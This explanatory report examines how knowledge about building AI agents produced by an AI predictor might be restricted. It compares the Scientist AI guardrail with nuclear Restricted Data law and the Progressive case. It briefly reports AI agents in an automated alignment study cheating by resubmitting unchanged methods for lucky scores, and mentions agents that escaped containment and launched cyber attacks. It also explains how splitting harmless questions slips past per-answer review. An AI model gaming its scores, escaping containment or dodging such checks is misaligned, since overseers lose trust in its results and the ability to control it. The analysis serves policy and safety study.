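# Secrecy Precedents for AI-Generated Knowledge About Building AI Agents

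## What an AI predictor could reveal about building agents, and how states restrict knowledge

Governments sometimes restrict technical knowledge as well as the weapons and machines that people make with it. They have restricted, or come close to restricting, nuclear weapon designs, encryption software and laboratory methods for making bird flu more transmissible. In those cases people produced the knowledge, usually a few results at a time.

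Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. Researchers already run AI systems that propose and test ideas about how to train other AI systems, and one group wants to build a system that would answer almost any scientific question, including questions about AI agents. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a program that books travel or writes and runs code. Some answers would be design insights, meaning information about agent design that would help someone build a more capable agent. If some of these insights turn out to be dangerous, somebody will have to decide who may see them, and the older restrictions on knowledge are the obvious models for doing so.

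### The Scientist AI proposal

The group works with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that the leading AI companies are taking a dangerous path by building general-purpose agents, which may come to resist shutdown or deceive the people who run them. As an alternative, they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would take no actions. It would be a predictor, a system that answers questions with probabilities and explanations and does not pursue goals.

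The design has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, in the form of statements about causes and effects. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory fits the data and lower if the theory is long. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. In standard Bayesian notation, with D for the observations and T for a theory:

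P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D), summed over all theories T

If one theory has weight 0.7 and gives Y a probability of 0.9, and its only rival has weight 0.3 and gives Y a probability of 0.2, the weighted average probability of Y is 0.69. Nobody can compute this average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate it.

Bengio and his co-authors think dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act in the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's means of acting to a single output, the probability. The system would keep no memory between questions, and its training would never reward it for what happened in the world after it answered.

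Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build safe superintelligent AI. For the third, human scientists would ask the predictor whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. Bengio and colleagues prefer a predictor to an agent for this job because an untrustworthy agent could propose code with hidden back doors. They add that people may need a superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue system. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if a Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and proves them safe enough to use.

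The 2025 proposal by Bengio and his co-authors acknowledges that the predictor could be misused. A user could ask it for help with a bioweapon or with propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer with ordinary software and feeding the results back in. As a defence, the proposal suggests a guardrail, in which a second copy of the system estimates the harm an answer could do and blocks the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The proposal adds that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks and calls for legislation, regulation and treaties, but it does not work out how such rules would apply to individual answers.

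A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines the guardrail more exactly. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, released it on 2 July 2026. Designers name a harmful event H. Before each release, the system estimates the probability of H if it gives the answer and if it stays silent. It converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. Suppose silence leaves a one-in-a-million chance of H and release would make it two in a million. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, as much as they would if the chance went from 10% to about 18%, so the rule can block answers that raise the probability of a rare disaster by only a tiny absolute amount.

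The rule applies to one answer at a time, though. The 2026 paper warns that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger effect, and someone must separately check or assume that the whole sequence is safe. This matters a lot for design knowledge, because a working design usually combines many small answers.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the risk of H above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from the argument. LawZero repeated this exclusion in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and said that it expects the system to speed up AI safety research and is now working on agentic extensions. On 11 September 2026, the group also published a blog post by Bengio,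 *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, on the causes of recent incidents in which agents escaped containment and launched cyber attacks.

No predictor of this kind exists at full strength. The design depends on a step that converts raw text into training data and separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The 2026 paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm, and most of the empirical testing has yet to be done. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the funding (in Canadian dollars) pays for more researchers and computing infrastructure. Until the system exists, what it could reveal about agents is partly guesswork.

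### How a safety answer can give away a working design

A harmless invented example shows the difficulty. A gardener wants a small program to run the watering pump in her greenhouse. Design A reads the soil sensor every hour and waters based on that reading. Design B plans a week of watering in advance. She asks a predictor whether design A will go a month without flooding the beds, then realizes the question is useless because a program that never switches on the pump also never floods them. So she asks whether each design will keep the plants alive for a month *and* never flood the beds. The predictor returns 0.95 for A and 0.60 for B, with the explanation that hourly readings let the program correct a mistake before water builds up.

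Her question about safety also told her about performance. The probability that a design is both safe and effective cannot be higher than the probability that it is effective, so A must work with a probability of at least 0.95. The explanation also gives her the reason, which applies to other programs. A neighbour who does not mind a flood can keep the hourly loop and remove the pump's limits.

Some answers about safety reveal nothing about how to build a useful agent. For example, knowing that a program can't flood the garden beds because it has no connection to the pump doesn't teach anyone how to grow tomatoes. But people would most want a predictor's answers about agents that are both safe and useful, and those answers reveal something about how to build them.

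The leak can be hard to see. Suppose the gardener has 1,024 candidate designs. She can ask whether the best one is among the first 512, then keep halving the remaining group, and ten confident yes-or-no answers will identify the best design. None of those answers describes a design, so an official who read them one by one would see no reason to block any of them.

It is unclear how far this applies to advanced agents. A few sentences from a predictor will not help anyone much in building them if their abilities depend mostly on computing power, data and long engineering work, but might help a lot if the missing pieces are ideas that fit in a paragraph.

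### AI systems that already produce findings about AI

Some evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In an earlier project, introduced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. The larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behaviour that a model's developers do not want. These included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

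For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the score where the other four could read it. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

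closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any term is zero, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. A separate check excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

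On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

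That comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct contest. Comparing 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not may be a fairer test of whether the agents need human direction. The two groups did about equally well.

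Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covers only the ten failures, so the result does not show that the two versions are almost equally safe overall.

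The agents produced 1,601 methods across the main experiments, each with its own write-up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are far too many for a person to check by rerunning them, so another copy of Claude reviewed the code before each run. A later scan found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

All of this research aims to make models safer, and it tackles problems with ready-made tests. Such agents would have much less to work with on a question that nobody knows how to score. But the search loop is tied to safety mainly by its tests and briefing. Someone who swapped in tests of agent skills would have a system for finding design insights, and Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capability to be easier to get than feedback on alignment. They also suggest training a forecaster to predict, before anyone runs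 a training method, whether it will work. That forecaster would cover one narrow class of design questions.

### The basic legal tools

Under **ordinary classification**, an authorised official judges that releasing a particular piece of information would damage national security and marks it secret. In the United States, President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification limits this power to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The power would therefore mostly not cover a private company's predictor. Restricted Data, the nuclear information that US law makes secret from its creation, needs no official's decision.

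**Prior restraint** is a government order that forbids publication in advance, typically a court injunction. American judges start from a strong presumption against such orders because the First Amendment protects speech and the press.

**Export control** requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. Intangible technology can be exported through an email, a download or an explanation over the phone, with no physical shipment to stop at the border. The US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

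**Deemed export** extends the same rule to people inside the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, US law counts this as an export to the engineer's country. A predictor that answers employees' questions could repeatedly make such exports without anyone sending a file abroad.

Under the **published exclusion**, export controls do not cover information already available to the public without restriction. Chen and colleagues put their code and tests on the public web, so that material would ordinarily be exempt. A private answer to one customer would not be, so the same sentence could need a licence when sent in a chat but not when published in an open journal.

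### Six facts for comparing restrictions

These tools differ in many ways, so we need a fixed set of questions to compare them. The table lists six and, as a trial, answers them for the guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI design, which is itself a small private system of restriction.

| Fact | Question | The predictor's own guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets the restriction off? | A predicted rise in the log-odds of a harm that the designers named |
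| Decision | Who decides, and when? | Software, before each release, using a threshold that people chose earlier |
| Reach | Whom does it bind? | Only the system that contains it |
| Forbidden act | What may nobody do? | Release that particular answer |
| End | How does the restriction stop? | The design has no expiry date or appeal |
| Capacity | How many items can it handle? | Every answer, at the cost of extra computation |

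The guardrail can review a large volume of material, but it can't stop another person or machine from arriving at the same result independently. A court order can bind a publisher who never agreed to any restriction, but a judge has to read the item first.

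## Restricted Data: the nuclear rule that makes information secret from its creation

In 1946, the US Congress created a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data. Everything in it is automatically secret, without anyone having to read it first, and is informally described as "born secret" or "born classified".

### From voluntary silence to the Act of 1946

Physicists began to withhold nuclear research before any government asked them to. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began in February 1939 to urge American, British and French colleagues to hold back results on uranium fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. This first attempt failed, mainly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. In April 1940, at a meeting of the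 government's uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit, since the government would do nothing. Two months later the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to read fission papers before journals printed them. The committee sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and journals would print them later under the original date so that the authors kept credit.

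The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and told workers only what their own jobs required. After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two. Many members also thought the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and during the debate news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, therefore covered nearly all nuclear information. Separating a predictor's answers about agent safety from its answers about agent design would probably be similarly difficult.

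Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and kept the category. In both versions, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

| Subject | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Material | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
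| Energy | "use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |

Special nuclear material mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The 1954 wording is still in force, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition follows it closely. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. It applies regardless of who produced the information, who paid for the work or whether anyone thinks it dangerous. Quist infers that it also covers foreign discoveries, because the 1954 Act lets officials move information about other countries' nuclear programmes out of the category.

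### What happens to a new discovery

Suppose a chemist, working alone and with her own money, finds a better way to separate uranium isotopes and writes it in a notebook. On a literal reading of the Act, the notebook immediately contains Restricted Data. According to Quist, the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to release it.

Access requires a security clearance, which the chemist does not have. Quist notes the odd result that a person could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act forbids her to pass the discovery to anyone without authorisation, though it does not forbid her to make it.

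Restricted Data stays secret until the government decides to declassify it, and the law sets no date on which the secrecy expires. The U.S. Code requires the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, to review the whole category continuously, to determine from time to time which data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to declassify those data. The Department of Energy now holds the Commission's power to declassify.

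Criminal penalties depend on the person's state of mind and, for one offence, on the person's job. The first three offences below come from the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section after it, and the fourth comes from the Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

- Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.
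- Anyone who communicates it with reason to believe that it will serve one of those ends faces up to ten years, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.
- Anyone who acquires it, or tries to, with the intent described in the first offence faces the same penalties as in the first.
- Government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, including former ones, commit an offence if they knowingly pass it to an unauthorised person. The prosecutor does not have to show any wish to harm the country.

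Congress dropped the death penalty for these crimes in 1969.

These conditions do not cover every disclosure by an outsider. If the chemist posts her method online out of pride, a prosecutor has to show that she had reason to believe someone would use it against the United States or to a foreign nation's advantage. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication, as it did in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive*.

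A company running a predictor would be even harder to prosecute. If a user asked about uranium and the answer contained a new enrichment method, that answer would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. The law's penalties depend on what people intend or have reason to believe, and people at the company might not read the answer until much later, if ever.

### Ordinary classification and the ownership condition

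Most American secrets fall under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which, unlike the nuclear rule, requires an official's decision and covers only government information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2026) defines that term to include information others produce for the government, but not other private information.

If a company builds a predictor with investors' money, runs it on its own computers and sells answers to customers, the government doesn't own or control those answers, and nobody produces them on its behalf. An official who found a dangerous answer could not classify it under the order, however much damage he expected it to do. This would change if the company ran the predictor under a defence contract, or if an answer reproduced a document the government had already classified.

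The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, met this limit in the late 1970s, when it wanted to protect the details of how private operators guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The executive order then in force let it classify the government's own security programmes, but not the operators' plans, because those were not part of a government programme. Congress had to pass a separate provision in 1980 to protect those plans.

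Congress argued over how likely the harm had to be before the Commission could withhold such information. According to Quist, an early draft allowed it if disclosure "could have" a significant adverse effect on public safety or national security. Legislators feared that this would let the Commission withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm. They also rejected "is likely to", because the Commission would then have to show that harm was more likely than not. They settled on "could reasonably be expected to have", which requires some probability of harm but doesn't specify how much. The designers of a predictor's guardrail have to set a numerical threshold instead.

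The six facts from the previous section show how differently the two systems work:

| Fact | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The information concerns one of the three nuclear subjects | An official judges that disclosure would damage national security |
| Decision | Congress decided for the whole category in advance; officials decide on release | An authorised official decides before the secrecy begins |
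| Reach | Everyone, including private inventors | People who hold government information |
| Forbidden act | Communicating the data to an unauthorised person | Disclosing the information to an unauthorised person |
| End | A decision to declassify, with no automatic date | A set date or event, or an earlier decision |
| Capacity | Unlimited on paper; in practice, whatever people recognise as nuclear data | Whatever officials have examined or covered in written guidance |

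The capacity row matters most for a predictor. A rule that applies at creation can cover a million new items as easily as one, because nobody has to process them. But nobody can protect an item until someone notices that it falls inside the category. The chemist may not know that her notebook contains Restricted Data, and the government may not know that the notebook exists.

Instructions for building a better AI agent concern neither atomic weapons nor special nuclear material, so they fall under none of the three categories of Restricted Data. Congress would have to create a new category to cover them, as some people have proposed.

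### What the government did with private inventions

The government is publicly known to have applied the rule to private work only a handful of times since 1946, almost always by request.

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their own research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier isotope moves outward. The Commission had earlier granted the companies permits to see secret nuclear information for this work, and all four agreed to stop.

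Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 1972 public notice in which the Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report whenever a process had worked, so that it could advise on secrecy. The information was already legally secret, but the Commission depended on inventors to come forward because it could not ask people it did not know about.

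In the early 1970s, a private company called KMS Fusion was working on laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. This resembles part of what happens in a hydrogen bomb, which probably explains the government's interest. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, recalled to Secrecy News that the government had considered some of the company's technology classified. He also called a published account of the case "inaccurate in many ways". Quist mentions disputes in the same period over a private company's fusion research but does not name the company.

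The best-documented case is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a laser process for enriching uranium. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. Secrecy News first reported that this was the only time the government had classified private information under the Atomic Energy Act, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Office of Classification at the time of the correction, knew offhand of at least one other case, involving a technology similar to another laser method, which separates isotopes in a vapour of metal atoms. Siebert added KMS Fusion, which came long before SILEX. Quist calls SILEX the first, but he means the first under a regulation that the department published in 1998.

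Under that regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and had to do so personally and in writing. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations, keeps this requirement and also requires the department to publish a notice afterward in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice does not have to reveal anything about the invention.

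This fits awkwardly with "born secret". Under the Act, the chemist's notebook is already Restricted Data, but under the regulation the department classifies it only if one of two very senior officials signs a decision. Her lawyer could argue that it is not Restricted Data until then, and the government could reply that a regulation cannot narrow a category that Congress defined. If secrecy begins at creation, a company running a predictor may be handling Restricted Data all day without knowing it. If secrecy requires a signature, one of the two officials would have to sign a decision for every new nuclear answer that the department wanted to keep secret.

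### Guides, reviewers and deadlines

Government officials rarely decide from first principles whether a single document is Restricted Data. They make written decisions about topics, which trained reviewers then apply to documents. The Department of Energy rewrote the rules for this process in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which took effect in January 2019.

When new nuclear information appears, the director of the Office of Classification makes an initial determination of whether it is Restricted Data. Until then, people must treat information that fits the definition as Restricted Data. The director first checks that nobody is using secrecy for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of law, avoiding embarrassment or restraining competition. The director then consults two lists. One has six areas presumed secret, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives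 and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. The other has fourteen areas presumed open, including basic science and civilian power reactors, but not uranium enrichment.

The director then weighs seven questions. One is whether the information is so widely known that keeping it secret would make the classification system look foolish. Four are whether publication would help someone defeat American weapons, help another country build its own, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. The last two concern the benefits of publication to the public and to government programmes. If significant doubt about the need for secrecy remains, the director cannot classify the information.

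Quist objected to the doubt rule in the 1998 version. He argued that if the Act makes information Restricted Data automatically, an official has no discretion to keep it out of the category and can only declassify it. He doubted that the Act allows declassification on the doubt rule's standard. The current rules have the same problem. They also require the director to find that release could reasonably cause undue risk, a condition that Congress did not put in the definition.

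After a determination, the topic goes into a classification guide, a written list of which facts are secret and at what level. When President Obama signed the 2009 order, agencies had more than 2,000 guides of all kinds in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Executive Order*. Reviewers called derivative classifiers apply the nuclear guides to documents. They must be trained before they start and every two years after that, and they may judge only subjects in which they have expertise. If no guide covers a document, the reviewer must refer the question to the director, who has 30 days to find existing guidance that applies and 90 days from receipt to report a new determination. Meanwhile, everyone must protect the document as secret.

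The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018) helps people notice nuclear secrets by listing warning signs under headings that follow the legal definition. FRD, or Formerly Restricted Data, is a related category for information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who writes something that may contain Restricted Data must send it to the department for review before publishing it, but the guides are available only to people with a need to know.

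The rules also cover facts that become sensitive only in combination. Reviewers may classify a statement that joins two harmless facts in a revealing way. They may also classify a collection of many similar unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness gives it enough added value. An official with this power could classify the gardener's ten yes-or-no answers from the previous section as a collection. But he would need to see all ten together, and no reviewer would if she spread her questions over several accounts or asked two different companies.

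Reviewers can apply one decision about a topic to thousands of documents, so the guides work well when the number of documents grows but the number of topics does not. A predictor might produce new topics, and each one could take up to three months to decide. The much larger system of ordinary classification is already far behind. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an August 2026 Air Force request to industry described outdated programs used by hundreds of officials, frequent errors and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a limited version due within 180 days. If the pilot works, AI may do the routine part of the reviewers' job, but the difficult part of reviewing a predictor's output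 would be the answers that no guide anticipated.

### How the category shrank

In 1946 nearly everything about atomic energy was secret. Under the first Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect national defence and security. Almost any nuclear fact might adversely affect them, so the test was hard to meet.

By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress responded in 1954 by changing the test for declassification to "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in return for benefits. It also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge. From 1955 the Commission loosened control over information that stayed secret, giving companies permits to use Restricted Data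 in their civilian business and creating a limited security clearance for people who needed only the less sensitive material.

Officials now presume that fourteen areas of nuclear information are open, including magnetic confinement fusion, the general theory of how plants produce nuclear material, and the time, place and approximate yield of American nuclear tests. But the director may still classify a new finding in an area that the department opened years ago, unless the finding is already widely available. Earlier interpretations of the Act did not allow officials to reclassify anything they had released.

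Restricted Data also keeps its status after a leak, even if a newspaper publishes it, whereas export controls generally exempt information that is already public. People with access may not confirm or comment on what they see in print, because doing so would reveal which parts are true. If a disclosure is authoritative enough, the department will consider declassifying the information.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule that would have made the nuclear classification regulations lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but left a parallel proposal open. Expiry would have removed the requirement for a senior signature on private inventions, which could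 have left private inventors with less protection than before. It would not have declassified anything, since the category comes from the Act.

### How much the scarcity of material helped

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial effort. Someone who learns a secret about bomb design still has to obtain the material, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy kept people from building bombs and how much the difficulty of getting the material did.

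Some of the best evidence that secrecy mattered comes from before the Act. In 1940 American scientists withheld a report showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons. That makes graphite, a form of carbon, a good moderator, the substance in a reactor that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. German scientists measured this absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water instead, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. One paper could matter that much partly because materials were scarce, so the German scientists could not make up for a wrong choice by buying more.

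The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb in 1949, three years after Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. Strict secrecy only briefly delayed a determined government that could build its own plants.

The 1954 Act relied less on secrecy and more on controlling nuclear material. Under the 1946 Act, Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors also helped it build weapons. In 1954 it agreed to share reactor technology and rely on safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Quist reads this as implicitly accepting that some countries might misuse the reactors. Sharing the technology on these terms would have made little sense if knowledge alone were enough to make a bomb. Officials could release most of what they knew because they could still monitor the uranium and plutonium.

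Scarcity also made it easier to deal with private inventors. Few companies can run a centrifuge laboratory, and those that can usually need permits, licences or government customers. The Commission could find these companies, and they had good reasons to cooperate, which may explain why four of them gave up their research without a court case. A magazine, by contrast, can print an article without a laboratory, permits, licences or government customers.

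Three of the four private technologies that drew the government's attention (centrifuges, SILEX and the similar laser process) were ways of separating isotopes. Officials presume that most general nuclear science is open, but they still guard the critical details of how to make fissile material. The difficulty of making it is what makes the published knowledge tolerable. A cheap and simple enrichment method would weaken that barrier, so it is the kind of private discovery officials most want to control.

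For AI agents, the closest equivalent to fissile material is computing power, which is expensive at the frontier, though ordinary companies buy and rent it every day. Design insights that sharply cut the computing power needed for a capable agent would resemble SILEX more than a bomb drawing, because they would reduce the need for the scarce ingredient. The government would also have a harder time finding the people who held these insights, since anyone with a rented server could try them.

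## United States v. The Progressive: can reconstructed knowledge be kept secret?

In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, who had never held a security clearance, had put it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government said the article contained Restricted Data, the nuclear information that US law makes secret from its creation, and court orders kept it out of print for about six months. The case came close to settling whether a person can create a secret by combining public facts, much as a predictor would do with its training text.

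### How Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland to look into secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. They believed that the mystery around the hydrogen bomb kept the public from debating it. Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses and worked as an air force officer, a commercial pilot and a carpenter. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and touring factories and museums. He persuaded a congressman to send the Department of Energy questions about plutonium, and the department classified them.

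In February 1979 Day sent a draft to four physicists. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes their reactions. The physicists found serious errors, no measurements, and a couple of ideas that had never occurred to them. They thought any competent physicist working on the problem would probably reach the same ideas, but they couldn't tell whether real warheads worked that way. One of them, George Stanford, worried that publication would remove some of the mystique and might prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique did not hold back any government with the industry and desire to build the bomb.

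Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article and then gave the draft to the Department of Energy.

According to Warren (1979), the federal judge who heard *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the editors sent the department their final version on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite that part so that the magazine could publish the rest. On 7 March its lawyer said the magazine would publish unless the government quickly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day and obtained a temporary order on 9 March.

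### The standard for stopping a publication in advance

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is one of two Supreme Court decisions that set the standard for prior restraint. The Court struck down a state law that let judges permanently shut down newspapers they found malicious, scandalous or defamatory. It left room for a narrow exception and gave wartime examples, saying nobody would question that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

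The other decision concerned the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop the newspapers from publishing it, because there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and the government had not justified one. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* supplied the test that mattered most in 1979. He accepted that the government was right about some of the documents, but he couldn't say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

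This test is hard to meet for technical knowledge. An enemy who learns when a troopship sails can sink it that week, but an article about a weapon does damage only if a foreign government reads it, decides to build the weapon, finds the money and factories, succeeds, and then uses the weapon or threatens to.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government admitted that some of Morland's information was public but argued that the article also had a core that nobody had published. It also claimed the power to censor information from public sources if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", that information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

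A selection of public facts contains information that the separate facts do not. Suppose a library has 10,000 gardening leaflets on open shelves, and someone needs a particular ten of them to build a greenhouse pump. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten leaflets, so it takes about 111 yes-or-no answers to pick out the right set. A list of the ten titles supplies all of those answers. One of the four physicists, Theodore Postol, ran into this problem during the case. He warned that some references in his own unclassified statement to the court might point readers to secret concepts in college textbooks.

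The defendants replied that any diligent reader could find what Morland had found, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. They argued that they therefore could not have had the legally required "reason to believe" that publication would help a foreign nation. They also called the predicted harm conjecture and noted that the country was not at war. DeVolpi and colleagues went further, arguing that an idea can't be kept secret if other people can deduce it without secret information, and that national security gives no reason for the Atomic Energy Act to cover such deductions.

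The two sides disagreed mostly about how much work the deduction takes and who can do it. The figure of 111 answers is for a reader who has no idea which leaflets matter. An expert would rule out most of the leaflets and need far fewer answers. Both sides could be right, because the physicists had in mind a well-qualified research group, while the government had in mind a country whose scientists might spend years on the wrong ideas.

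### Warren's decision

The only federal judge in western Wisconsin withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Warren's court in Milwaukee. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested that Warren appoint a panel of independent experts. He declined, saying that it would only add to the opinions he already had, and relied on written statements and the lawyers' arguments. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could publish. Without clearances, they could not attend the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what they had missed.

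The government's most important scientific witness was Hans Bethe, whose article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950. Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in Morland's manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew them.

On 26 March Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the whole case. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant and asking the right questions. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren took this to show that a gifted person can learn from public material what others cannot see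 in it. The defence could also have used the example, since it showed that the figure could be calculated from a photograph in a popular magazine.

Warren thought Morland's article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from mistakes, though he did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s left a step out of their description of the chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, though the step now seems elementary. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence that the knowledge was hard to find, because many countries lacked the factories or had no military use for such a large weapon.

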